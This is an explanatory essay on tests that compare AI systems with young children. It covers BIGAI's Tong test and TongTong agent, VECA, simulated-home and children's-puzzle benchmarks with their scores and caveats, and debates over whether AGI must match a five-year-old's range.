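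The agent has a toddler's body with 47 bones, two eyes, soft skin that registers touch, and ears that can locate sounds. Researchers can make it control every joint or let it use ready-made movements such as crawling and grabbing.

Each item is worth 2 points for a consistent skill, 1 for an emerging skill and 0 for none. In the real test an examiner watches the child and chooses the score, whereas in VECA a program scores the agent. For example, the program counts the agent as looking at an object if the agent's head points within about 18 degrees of the object. This rule is easy to apply, but it can't distinguish looking at a toy from facing it and looking past it.

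The standard Bayley tables, based on about 1,700 typically developing children, convert the total score into an age. Park and colleagues trained two learning programs, one that was rewarded for scoring points and one that sought out things it had failed to predict. After a million training steps, the programs reached the level of a five-month-old.

Even that probably overstates the programs' ability, because they had practiced on the same 81 tasks and the babies whose results are in the tables had not. An agent that moved at random could also score on many of the tasks given enough attempts, though it rarely got the full 2 points. A single success on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence of skill.

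### How the Tong test defines a task

BIGAI's Tong test, which first appeared in 2023, is the most ambitious of these designs. "Tong" is how the Chinese character for "general" is pronounced. The original article by Peng and colleagues is a proposal and doesn't give results for any AI system. It defines a task as a pair of sets:

T = (φ initial, φ target)

Each φ (phi) is a set of states of the simulated world that count as the same for the purposes of the task:

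φ = {s | fᵢ(s) = tᵢ, i = 1, 2, …, k}

Here s is a complete state of the world at one moment. Each f is a feature of that state, such as the distance between two objects, and t is the value that the feature must have. The set contains every state in which all k features have their required values. Peng and colleagues use sets because a complicated world is hardly ever in exactly the same state twice. In their cup-filling example, the cup can be anywhere, as long as it starts empty and ends full.

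A state also has a social part, which is what each agent believes, expressed as probabilities. In the false-belief task from the previous section, the marble is in the box but Sally thinks it is almost certainly in the basket. A tester could ask a machine to correct her belief, which would change the social part of the state without moving the marble. Tasks get harder as they require changing more of the state. Pressing a button is one of the simplest tasks, and making a tool for another task is much harder.

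The simulator describes each scene with a "parse graph", a diagram of its parts and how they are related in space, time and cause. For example, a kitchen contains a table, the table supports a cup, and the cup holds water. A "fluent" is anything that can change over time, such as how full the cup is. To create a new task, the simulator chooses some objects, gives their fluents one set of values for the start and another for the end, and builds a 3D scene to match. It repeats this for every test so that agents can't pass by memorizing the room. People can also enter some scenes through virtual reality, which makes those scenes less predictable.

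### Abilities, values and the cup at the edge of the table

Peng and colleagues divide what they test into two systems. The U-system covers abilities in vision, natural language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning, each with five levels. The V-system covers values, which also have five levels, from survival needs through emotional and social values to concern for the group.

A value here is a function that makes an agent prefer some states to others, such as tidy rooms to messy ones. This value gives the agent a goal, and knowledge of cause and effect limits how the agent can reach that goal. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a hungry monkey wants bananas but can't jump two meters straight up, so it climbs the tree.

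A tester can test an agent's abilities by setting it tasks, but to test its values, the tester puts it in a situation without a clear goal and watches what it does. For example, if the agent moves a cup from near the edge of a table to somewhere safer without anyone mentioning it, Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent values safety.

### From a messy table to six numbers

Their scoring example is cleaning a table, which they say might require level 2 in vision, level 3 in motor skills, level 3 in cognition and reasoning, and level 2 in values. The other details below are made up to show how the parts fit together.

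Suppose the simulator builds a kitchen with two dirty plates and a puddle of juice on the table. The initial set contains every state with two plates and one puddle on the table. The target set contains every state with no plates or puddles on the table. It also needs a third feature, no broken plates, because otherwise an agent could succeed by sweeping everything onto the floor.

Nobody tells the agent to clean up. If it starts anyway, it has to notice the mess, work out where the plates will stand without toppling, carry them there and wipe the table. The simulator then checks whether the final state is in the target set. If it is, the agent has shown at least the four levels the task requires. If someone had asked it to clean the table, success would still be evidence of its abilities, but would be little evidence of whether it values tidiness.

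The agent's level in each dimension is the highest level of task it can complete, so the tester gives it other tasks too:

| Dimension | Level needed to clean the table | Other tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 2 | Passes level 3, fails level 4 | 3 |
| Natural language | Not given | Passes level 4, fails level 5 | 4 |
| Cognition and reasoning | 3 | Fails level 4 | 3 |
| Motor skills | 3 | Fails level 4 | 3 |
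| Learning | Not given | Passes level 1, fails level 2 | 1 |
| Values | 2 | Fails level 3 | 2 |

The final result is the list of six numbers, (3, 4, 3, 3, 1, 2). Unlike an average, the list shows that this agent is bad at learning. But if the agent had failed to clean the table, the tester would have had to give it simpler tasks to find out which of the four requirements caused the failure.

Five levels in each of six dimensions make 15,625 combinations, before counting the different scenes for each, so a tester would have to choose a sample. Peng and colleagues do not specify how many tasks an agent has to pass at a level, or whether it has to pass them consistently.

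### TongTong, the simulated child

BIGAI also built TongTong, an agent for this kind of world that looks like a girl of three or four, and unveiled it in January 2024. In *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICLR, Song-Chun Zhu described TongTong's design as a cognitive architecture combined with U functions for skills and V functions for values. He presented it as a way to use "small data for large tasks" instead of training on huge amounts of data.

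The institute's claims about TongTong's age have risen quickly. Beijing Municipal Government (2024) reported that it behaved like a child of three to four, according to the Tong test and a related rating standard. In March 2025, Global Times (2025) put version 2.0 at five to six years, but gave the previous year's age as two to three, which doesn't match the Beijing figure. Yin, Lu and Li (2025) reported that researchers expected it to reach the full cognitive abilities of a six-year-old by late 2025. Peking University's *Civilization in the making* then said it had "grown" into a six-year-old. Version 3.0 followed in March 2026, according to Smartotics (2026).

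These figures seem to come from the institute and its partners, or from news reports that repeat them. BIGAI built the agent and designed the test. Nobody outside the institute seems to have published a comparison of TongTong with real children, so the ages are unconfirmed claims. They may be accurate, but developers who write both the test and the agent can easily favor tasks their agent does well, even unintentionally.

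The public demonstrations are consistent with some childlike abilities but can't establish an age. In one video, TongTong noticed spilled milk and fetched a towel to mop it up. In August 2026 BIGAI showed Tong Xiaoyu, a physical robot that it says runs TongTong's complete architecture. Han (2026), reporting for China Science Daily, describes the robot giving a slide presentation, answering questions when people interrupted, and resuming where it had stopped. Keeping track of an interrupted task is a useful ability, but quite different from those needed to tidy a bedroom.

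### Do the levels match children's ages?

To set the ability levels, Peng and colleagues drew on infant milestones, the judgment of AI experts, and how AI has progressed, so a level can't be read as an age. Level 3 might correspond to a two-year-old in vision and a five-year-old in motor skills, but the article has no data from children to show whether it does.

To turn levels into ages, someone would have to give the same tasks to children of different ages and record how many pass. VECA can draw on such data for the original Bayley test, but not for its simulated version. BIGAI now seems to be moving in this direction. Its *General Testing*, which describes the current test, links results to children aged three to four and five to six. It also lists tests that compare machines and children on the same tasks, such as tidying a room.

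Even with good data from children, a test might misjudge a machine. A child who can do a level 4 task can usually do the level 2 tasks as well, so the highest level she reaches is a fair summary of her ability. A machine with uneven abilities might pass at level 4 and fail at level 2, and recording only its highest level would hide that failure. A better rule would credit an agent with a level only if it passes most of the tasks at that level and at every level below it.

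### Is a simulated kitchen enough?

A simulation saves money, avoids accidents and makes it easier to repeat a test exactly, which Park and colleagues say is hard to do for the Bayley procedure with existing robots. A simulator can also generate thousands of virtual kitchens, more than any laboratory could afford to build.

However, it leaves out much of what makes a real kitchen difficult, such as wet plates that slip, cloths that bunch up and drawers that stick halfway. If the simulator replaces all of this with a ready-made "grab" movement, the agent only has to decide what to pick up. Success then shows that the agent can plan a chore, but not that it could do the chore with a real body. Failure is more informative, because an agent that can't work out how to clean a table when grabbing always works probably couldn't do it when grabbing sometimes fails, unless its failure was caused by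 confusing graphics or controls in the simulator.

One way to check would be to run some of the same tasks in both worlds and see whether the agents that do well in one also do well in the other. A site in Beijing could now host something like this. People's Daily Online's *'Robot kindergarten' opens in Beijing* (2026) describes its separate zones for testing, learning and interaction. A company that makes touch sensors set it up with a team led by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from rewards. The founders have announced no connection with the Tong test, but the site is close to the physical preschool that Adams and colleagues imagined.

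### Does moving the cup show a concern for safety?

An agent might move the cup because it wants to prevent an accident, because it likes cups in the middle of tables, or because its developers trained it on scenes with cups near edges. If it leaves the cup alone, it may not care, or it may not have seen the cup or realized that it could fall. So the value score depends on the agent's abilities as well as its values.

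Before TongTong fetched the towel for the spilled milk, its developers had programmed it to like things tidy, according to Xinhua's *China embraces AI boom, diverse application scenarios* (2024). This preference counts as a value under the definition Peng and colleagues use, because it drives behavior. The video may show that TongTong can turn a general preference into a specific action that nobody requested, but it doesn't show that TongTong cares about the mess in the way a person might, or that it would develop such a preference by itself.

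A tester could learn more by varying the scene. Suppose a full glass is near the edge of one table and an empty paper cup is near the edge of another. An agent concerned with safety should move the glass first, whereas one that likes neatness has no reason to move either one first. The tester could add a person who says she wants her glass left where it is, and a toddler about to run past. If the agent's choices make sense across many scenes like these, the tester would have much better reason to say that it values safety.

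It is also unclear why values should have levels. Someone who can read a novel can usually read a street sign, but an agent could care about a group of people without wanting to survive. Many people would prefer such a machine. Although a higher number for vision means better sight, a higher number for values needn't mean a better or more mature agent.

### What an adapter does to the score

The Tong test assumes an agent with all five abilities, but most AI models lack at least one. A language model, for example, has no motor skills. Peng and colleagues would use an adapter, software that supplies the missing abilities from a built-in library. If the language model outputs an instruction to pick up a plate, the library moves the arm.

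This lets testers evaluate many more systems, but it changes what the result means. If the combination cleans the table, the tester should credit the motor level to the library, not the model. If it fails because the arm knocked over a glass, the model may not have caused the failure. The adapter could even affect abilities it isn't supposed to supply. For example, if it gives the model a written list of the objects in the room, the model no longer has to find them.

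A tester can treat an adapter much like a harness. Everyone should use the same adapter, and the results should leave blank any ability the adapter supplies. The tester should also run the adapter with a very simple program in place of the model, to see how much it achieves without the model. Scores for reasoning or values could still be useful under these conditions.

### Goertzel's objection to a single test

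In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* (2023), Goertzel calls the test "fairly reasonable" but says that it tests "human-capable AGI", not AGI in general, because an intelligent machine very unlike a human might do badly at cleaning tables. He also doubts that any single test could be decisive even for humanlike AGI, because intelligence has many dimensions and different systems will be good at different ones. He says that intelligence, unlike temperature, isn't defined precisely enough to measure accurately just by building the right instrument. He would use such tests to study systems still in development.

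His own preschool fits this advice, since it is a collection of activities with no single pass mark. The six numbers of the Tong test partly fit it too. A developer can see from them that an agent reasons well but learns poorly, and then work on its learning. The developer couldn't see this from a single age, such as TongTong's six years. A parent deciding whether to let the agent carry hot soup would also learn more from its motor level than from a single age.

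## How do AI systems do on tasks that young children manage?

In 2025, AI models did very badly at household tasks in a simulated home. They also did badly on picture puzzles for children, though some models have since done nearly as well as adults on one set of these puzzles. Most published scores are for models that are more than a year old, and only some of the studies tested children.

### Three stages and a "cognitive age"

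*Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of AGI into three stages. In the general stage, a system acquires common sense and learns to adapt. The paper compares this stage to a child's development from birth to six. In the specialized stage, the system masters particular fields such as mathematics or the board game Go, much as adolescents master school subjects. In the applicable stage, it has to use its abilities in the real world, for example in robots or self-driving cars.

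Peng and colleagues think the general and specialized stages can overlap, because they expect progress in each to help the other. But they recommend reaching a threshold of general competence first, and complain that AI researchers have often skipped this step, as with chess programs. Developers have mostly gone ahead with specialized skills such as mathematics anyway.

For the general stage, Peng and colleagues want to measure a system's "cognitive age" by comparing it with data on how children develop. They chose eight household tasks meant to require the skills of a five- or six-year-old, including packing a suitcase, tidying a desk and solving puzzles. The tasks take place in a virtual home with simulated family members and teachers. People can also try the tasks, using virtual reality and motion tracking.

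Peng and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and two Chinese models, Qwen and Doubao. They ran each task 10 to 15 times and averaged the scores. On simpler tasks, such as working out what a button does, the models came close to 30 out of 100, which the researchers treat as baseline competence. They did well on tasks that depend mostly on language, such as choosing a gift, and badly on puzzles and cleaning a room. GPT-4o came first in five of the eight tasks.

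A score of 30 out of 100 can't be read as an age, and comparing it with children's scores in the same virtual home could mislead. A six-year-old who easily tidies her own desk might do much worse in a headset, which could make a machine look more mature than it is.

### Seventeen models in a simulated home

In September 2025, a team with some of the same members published a larger experiment in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They tested 17 models on what appear to be the same eight tasks, which they call "composite" because each requires several abilities at once.

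At each step, the model receives three pictures of the room, one looking straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. For most tasks it also gets a written list of the objects in the room, with their names, colors and positions. It replies with a short explanation and a command, such as to walk to a particular cup and pick it up. Software moves a virtual person accordingly and sends back new pictures. The task ends when time runs out or the model signals it has finished.

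| Task | How testers score it | Best score out of 100 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a gift | Correct answers | 69.1 | GPT-5 |
| Counting objects in a room | Correct answers | 54.0 | o3 |
| Setting a table | Neat, sensible arrangement | 28.7 | GPT-5 |
| Tidying a room | Share of items put away correctly | 23.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Building with blocks | Similarity to the target shape | 12.5 | Doubao 1.5 |
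| Packing a bag | Points for suitable items | 12.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Doing a jigsaw puzzle | Pieces in the right place | 8.0 | Grok 3 |
| Working out what buttons do | Correct answers | 5.0 | Doubao 1.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, at 24.53. GPT-5 averaged 21.54, GPT-4o 16.45, and Llama 3.2, the weakest model, 2.81. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on choosing gifts and counting objects, where it mainly had to look and answer in words. It averaged 58 on those two tasks and 13 on the other six.

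The button task also ends with an answer in words, but the model has to press the buttons to find out what they do. GPT-4o scored 3.33 on it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero, although Peng and colleagues say their four models, including GPT-4o, scored close to 30 on understanding buttons. Such a large difference probably comes from how each team set up or scored the task, which is a good reason not to rely much on the exact scores.

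Zhang and colleagues didn't test any people, because they assumed that humans could reliably do everyday tasks from early childhood. Humans surely can with real tables and toys, but it is less obvious that they could tidy a virtual bedroom by typing commands after looking at three still pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 75 points, and we don't know how many of those a person would have earned with the same controls. Zhang and colleagues also didn't make the tasks equally difficult, so a different mix of household jobs could have produced quite a different average.

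### A much smaller gap on questions about a room

BIGAI's other recent test gives a much more favorable result. In *Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to test an agent in the home where it would work, since developers may have trained it on public benchmarks. Their agent wanders around a simulated home while software turns what the agent sees into tasks and then recombines them. For example, a request to find an object by name can become a request to find the object shown in a picture.

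This produced 87,876 tasks from ten homes. He and colleagues selected 848 and used them to compare eight models with seven people, presumably adults. On BIGAI's leaderboard, which averages scores across seven kinds of question, people scored 74.74, o3 scored 67.70 and GPT-5 scored 60.76.

| Kind of question | People | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 74.5 | 42.0 |
| Marking where an object is in a picture | 49.1 | 37.0 |
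| Deciding whether an object is in view | 62.4 | 43.6 |
| Describing how objects are related | 89.0 | 94.0 |
| Counting objects | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| Counting patterns | 80.4 | 78.4 |
| Counting reflections in mirrors | 83.0 | 98.0 |

The mirror questions partly tested careful reading. Most scenes had no mirror, so the right answer was often zero, but people tended to count the real objects instead. Without these questions, the averages would be about 73 for people and 63 for o3, and the gap would grow from 7 points to almost 11. The gap on naming objects is over 30 points, even though naming is among the first things children learn to do with words.

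o3 also took part in the composite test, where it averaged only 22.88. The main reason for the difference is that most of the composite tasks require a long series of actions, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time. On the composite tasks of counting objects and choosing gifts, o3 averaged 60, which is fairly close to its score on the questions from He and colleagues. On the other six, it averaged about 11.

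The two totals also mean different things. A score of 67.70 looks good partly because people made many mistakes on the same questions, but nobody knows what people would score on the composite tasks.

He and colleagues tested only GPT-4o and o1 on 100 tasks that required moving through a room to find something, and they left the results out of the average. GPT-4o found its target within ten steps 62% of the time, and o1 38% of the time. o1 often moved away from an object that was already in view. GPT-4o sometimes stopped searching if it couldn't see the object from its starting point, or moved towards its reflection in a mirror.

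In June 2026, BIGAI's leaderboards for both tests still listed models from 2025. No results from the leading models of late 2026 seem to be public.

### Puzzles that need no body

Testing a model on children's picture puzzles avoids many of the complications of giving it a virtual body. In *Easy for Children, Hard for AI*, Liu, Wu and colleagues created ChildBench, a set of 5,346 questions like those in preschool workbooks. The tasks include identifying which of several overlapping shapes is on top, finding the odd one out and following a tangled line from a piece of fruit to a basket.

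The 96% score for five-year-olds comes from two children, who answered 100 of the questions with their parents present. Liu and colleagues scored strictly, counting an answer as correct only if both children got it right. But two children are too few to show much about five-year-olds in general, and the parents may have helped a little.

| Type of question | Five-year-olds | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
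|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | 93% | 10% | 24% |
| Visual reasoning | 90% | 34% | 40% |
| Telling pictures apart | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Counting | 100% | 67% | 42% |
| Following lines | 100% | 38% | 16% |
| All questions | 96% | 44.6% | 37.4% |

Some much smaller models beat both of these after further training (tuning). Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), improved from 32.86% to 52.01% after training on questions from the same benchmark. A tuned model with 38 billion parameters reached 63.52%. The untuned scores are the ones to compare with the child's range.

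*Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents KidGym, a set of 12 small games on a grid inspired by the Wechsler intelligence tests, mainly the WPPSI for preschoolers. Each game has three levels of difficulty. Models choose from a list of actions such as "pick up the basketball", so they don't have to control individual movements. The table gives success rates for six of the games at the easiest level.

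| Game | o3 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering which items appeared | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Sorting animals by a made-up rule | 97% | 100% | 99% | 50% |
| Getting through a maze with locked doors | 87% | 97% | 95% | 38% |
| Finding the missing piece of a familiar picture | 83% | 74% | 81% | 25% |
| Collecting an exact number of items | 30% | 36% | 72% | 15% |
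| Assembling an abstract four-piece puzzle | 26% | 30% | 19% | 25% |

KidGym's human baseline comes from university students aged 20 to 25, who succeeded more than 90% of the time in every game and at every level. KidGym has no scores from children, who would presumably find some of the games harder. For instance, sorting animals by a rule that contradicts what you know about them resembles the rule-switching that three-year-olds find difficult.

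The models did much worse on the harder levels. GPT-5's success rate fell from 97% in the easiest maze to 11% in the hardest, where random choices succeed 12% of the time. In the item-collecting game, Ye and colleagues found that models often mistook a cluster of two or three objects for a single object.

### Have the gaps narrowed?

The clearest progress is on BabyVision, a test that Chen, Xie and colleagues published in January 2026. It has 388 questions that need good eyesight but little language, such as tracing a path through a maze or counting stacked blocks when some are hidden. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 14.2%.

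The BabyVision team also gave a 20-question version to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 at one school, with 20 children in each age group. Most of the leading models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

Scores rose a great deal later in the year. The Hugging Face model card for Kimi K3, a system from the Chinese company Moonshot, lists a score of 85.7% for it and scores between 81.2% and 90.5% for four rivals. The best of these is less than four points below the adults' score.

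These newer models could write and run Python code while answering, which lets them enlarge part of a picture or measure the distance between two points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this tool rather than better vision, and the children had no such help. Still, the use of code probably won't matter to someone who wants to know whether an AI system can solve these puzzles. In January, the best model, which didn't have this tool, got only half of them right.

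ChildBench contains many similar puzzles, so today's models would probably do much better on it than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. But no ChildBench or KidGym scores seem to be public for the leading models of late 2026.

Progress is less clear in the best comparison with real children. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) used results from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. Its six tasks come from a set that psychologists had already checked for reliability, whereas most of these benchmarks use homemade puzzles. Many of the children were much older than the young child in question, but the sample did include five-year-olds.

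The models, including GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, were good at vocabulary, understanding sentences and mathematics, but poor at choosing the picture that completes a pattern. On mental rotation, where the child decides which of two shapes is a turned version of a third and which is its mirror image, every model did about as well as guessing.

The models and children also did well on different questions. Children did relatively better at addition and rotating flat shapes, while the models did relatively better at fractions and rotating three-dimensional shapes. So a model with the same total score as a seven-year-old may not be able to solve the same problems.

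Tan and colleagues did find that in mathematics, sentence understanding and stories about other people's beliefs, the smallest models tended to make the same mistakes as less able children, who were often younger.

The mental rotation results may partly reflect the testing conditions. Tan and colleagues limited the commercial models to 2,048 tokens per answer, which leaves little room to work through a problem. The models might score higher with more tokens and the ability to run code, which may have raised scores on BabyVision.

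### Robots in real homes

None of these studies used a physical robot. He and colleagues used a simulator because robots still performed too poorly, and Zhang and colleagues call the lack of real-world trials a key limitation of their work.

In the many videos of robots doing chores, the companies that make the robots choose the room, the chore and which attempt to show. Sometimes a person is controlling the robot. In October 2025 Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal watched Neo, a home robot from the company 1X, load a dishwasher while an employee in a virtual-reality headset operated the robot.

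In a measured trial, the testers choose the chores and scoring rules beforehand and report failures as well as successes. The company Physical Intelligence ran a similar trial in April 2025 with π0.5, a model that controls two-armed wheeled robots. It tested the robots in homes where they had never trained, on chores such as putting dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket, and gave partial credit for each step. The robots completed many of the steps but made mistakes. Robots that had trained in more homes did better in new ones, and after about 100 training locations they did nearly as well as a version that had practiced in the test rooms.

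This is good evidence that a robot can do familiar chores in an unfamiliar home, but the training had included the same kinds of cleaning, so it isn't evidence that a robot can do chores it wasn't trained on. A young child can help with a chore she has never tried, such as picking up spilled beads, after someone explains what to do. Robots may well have improved since π0.5, but nobody seems to have given robots and young children the same unfamiliar chores and compared the results.

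### What causes the failures?

An agent that leaves a sock under the bed may not have noticed the sock, may have forgotten it, or may have had no command for reaching under a bed. The final score is the same in each case, but the studies contain some clues about which explanation is right.

Poor vision explains part of the problem. In KidGym, o3 usually found the missing piece of a picture if the picture showed something it could name, but it was no better than chance at assembling abstract shapes. Sharper images raised o3's success at collecting items from 30% to 59% but didn't help GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues think models lose detail because they turn pictures into something like a verbal description. When models follow a line through a tangle, they describe each bend and then switch to the wrong line at a crossing. This would also explain why code might help, since a program can follow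 a line without describing it.

But poor vision can't fully explain the results in the simulated home. For most of those tasks, the models had a written list of the objects and their locations, and the best model still put away less than a quarter of the items when tidying a room.

Clumsiness can't explain much of the models' poor performance either, because they could use ready-made commands for walking to an object and picking it up. Peng and colleagues blame some of GPT-4o's low scores on poor motor coordination, but the testers supplied the software that moved its virtual body, so this isn't a limitation of the model itself. Motor control matters much more for a real robot.

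That leaves planning and the harness, which are hard to tell apart. In two tests, changing the harness raised scores without making the puzzles themselves any easier. o3's success rate in the hardest KidGym maze rose from 27% to 73% when Ye and colleagues asked it to write out its reasoning first, so its original score reflected the way they asked the question as well as its ability to plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ChildBench questions with several pictures rose from 19% to 54% when the testers combined the pictures into a single image.

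The harness could matter even more in a long household task. Zhang and colleagues gave the models no separate memory system or extra tools because they wanted to measure what each model could do by itself. This choice is reasonable, but it may have lowered the scores, since preserving a model's reasoning between steps made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3.

A tester could find out how much the harness matters by asking adults to do the composite tasks under the same conditions as the models, with three still pictures, a list of objects and typed commands. Letting the adults use their hands in virtual reality wouldn't answer the question, because the models can't do that. If the adults also left most of the room untidy, the controls would be the main problem. If they tidied it easily, the tester could give the models a memory, more pictures or time to reason, one at a time, and see which improved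 their results.

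## Would an AGI have to match a young child's range?

Nobody writing about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) seems to have said outright that an AGI must be able to solve the problems a young child can. Several researchers have come close. Adams and colleagues criticized Watson and Deep Blue for lacking a five-year-old's common sense, which suggests a minimum requirement for AGI. Peng and colleagues compare the first stage of AGI to a child's first six years. Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015), in *Safe Baby AGI*, predict that any practical AGI will "unavoidably" begin in a babylike state.

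The closest claim in alignment writing is probably a remark by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with fellow researcher Abram Demski. Benson-Tilsen says that children mostly form ideas for themselves. For example, a toddler works out what a chair is largely on her own, then attaches the word "chair" to that idea. He thinks people are really asking about this ability when they ask whether AGI is close. He treats the child as an example of how a general machine would learn, but doesn't specify which problems it would have to solve.

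### Three meanings of "match"

Suppose a five-year-old can solve 100 problems, from finding a hidden toy to settling whose turn it is. A machine can solve 70 of them and 10,000 others that she can't, such as proving theorems and processing invoices. The machine matches her if that means solving at least as many problems, but not if it means solving all the problems she can, because it can't solve 30 of them.

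The count depends on how the problems are divided up. If the 10,000 extra ones were invoices in 10,000 different layouts, they could fairly be counted as one problem, and the machine would solve 71 problems to the child's 100. Counting is even less help if the ranges are infinite. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, notes that an agent could be general in infinitely many domains and still cover only part of what another agent can learn. Similarly, you can pair the whole numbers with the even numbers forever (1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6), so by this method there are equally many of each, although the even numbers leave out every odd one.

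It makes more sense to ask whether the machine can solve the same problems as the child, but requiring all 100 would be too strict. If each of her classmates had a 90% chance of solving any given problem, and the problems were unrelated, only about one in 38,000 would solve them all. The real share would be higher, since children who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. A fairer standard is what a typical classmate solves, about 90 of the 100, and the machine still falls short with 70. Which 30 it fails also matters. It may only need a better body if they all involve catching and climbing, but it probably lacks something more basic if they are scattered across objects, people and games.

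"Match" can also mean learning to solve new problems as readily as the child does, which the totals don't measure. If engineers spent a month preparing the machine for each of its 10,070 problems, more than 800 years of work in all, the machine may still be very bad at learning by itself. Steven Byrnes, in *What do I mean by artificial general intelligence*, describes AGI as a single design whose copies could learn every job in the economy, without researchers developing a new version for each one. He compares this with the human brain, which has hardly changed in 100,000 years, yet an ordinary person can learn to use a computer mouse with a few hours' practice.

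Machines have usually needed far more practice than people. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* points out that a teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars had logged millions of hours and were still working up to highways and snow. The comparison is a little unfair, since the teenager had already spent about 70,000 waking hours learning to see and judge distances, but that is still much less than millions of hours.

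There is a similar gap in language. GPT-3 learned from thousands of times as many words as a young child hears. Demski thinks better training could close some of this gap. He cites the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much language as a child gets, and says some of these models were as competent as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 is much worse than the models people were arguing about.

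The comparison also depends on whether a model's training counts. GPT-6 Astra mastered the games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than most people, but if its training is included, the child learns from far less experience.

### The child's range as a minimum requirement

One common definition of AGI, according to Goldfeder and colleagues, is an AI that can do everything a human can do. By that definition, an AGI would have to match almost all of a young child's range, because humans can do things like find hidden toys and tidy bedrooms. The only possible exceptions are problems that young children solve better than adults, as in some of Gopnik's experiments with blocks. If "a human" means a typical adult, an AGI could lack the few abilities that fade as people grow up.

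Other definitions require less:

| An AGI is a machine that can... | Does it have to solve a young child's problems? |
|---|---|
| Do everything a human can do | Yes, including the physical ones |
| Match a well-educated adult in ten mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Mostly the mental ones |
| Match people at most cognitive tasks (Google DeepMind) | No, because it could fail many of them and still manage "most" tasks |
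| Outperform people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | No, except where a job needs the same abilities |
| Learn any human skill as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | It has to be able to learn to, about as fast as people do |
| Learn anything that any other agent can learn (Yampolskiy) | It has to be able to learn to, along with much that no human could |

No human meets the standard set by Yampolskiy's definition of AGI, so he thinks human-level AI and AGI are different things. He imagines a company announcing a human-level AI that can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorize a phone number, and explaining that most people can't either.

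One objection is that the requirement is arbitrary, even if it follows from a popular definition. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system may fail tasks that seem obvious to us and still have general intelligence. Yampolskiy gives examples of tasks that AI programs can do but unaided humans can't, such as estimating a speaker's face from a voice recording, or telling from a photograph of the back of someone's eye whether they smoke. We don't conclude from these examples that humans lack general intelligence, so a machine's inability to tidy a bedroom might not show that it lacks general intelligence either.

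I think this objection is strong against a test with only a few tasks, but much weaker against one with 100 varied tasks. People almost never need to judge a stranger's smoking habits from his retina, but they deal with misplaced objects and other people's misunderstandings all day. A system that fails a third of such problems has a large gap in its range, if range means the problems people actually have. Defenders of the requirement could also relax it to let a machine start out unable to solve some of the child's problems, such as jigsaw puzzles, as long as it can learn to solve them with about as much help as a child needs.

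### The child's range as a sufficient sign

On this reading, a machine with a young child's abilities would already have general intelligence and would only need schooling, but it would have to be able to learn from it. A machine that stayed at a five-year-old's level could put away toys and take turns, but it couldn't keep accounts or wire a house.

Two machines that can each solve all 100 of the girl's problems would get the same score on the first day. If one then learns to solve 20 more every month while the other learns none, the first could solve 2,500 after ten years. Only that machine would be likely to become useful to an employer.

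Adams and colleagues quote John Laird and Robert Wray, who drew up a list of requirements for AGI and warned that a design that meets some of them may not extend to the others without losing what it already had. For instance, a machine that learns to read might become worse at noticing when someone is upset. Children's brains also change a great deal as they grow, so a machine may have to do more than add facts to a fixed design. Adams and colleagues allow a system to change its structure dramatically over time, as long as it makes the changes itself, without a programmer.

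How much reassurance the first day's score gives also depends on whether general intelligence comes in degrees. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* sets out the view that a system either has it or doesn't, "with nothing in-between". On this view, a five-year-old presumably has it, so a machine that solved her problems the way she does would have it too, and its other abilities could be expected to improve rapidly. But *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that generality does come in degrees. If so, a machine could reach a five-year-old's level and stay there.

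People who accept the sign as sufficient can reply that almost every five-year-old goes on to learn adult skills, and that a childlike machine must also be able to learn. Nils Nilsson similarly recommended building "educable systems" with limited built-in abilities, which people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs.

But five-year-olds' later progress is evidence about children, and it may not apply to AI models. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen describes a "broken inference". If a person talks sensibly about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, you can assume she has an intuitive grasp of it and would recognize the same structures elsewhere. He says you can't assume this about a language model that produces the same sentences. The same caution applies to a model that correctly predicts where Sally will look for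 her marble.

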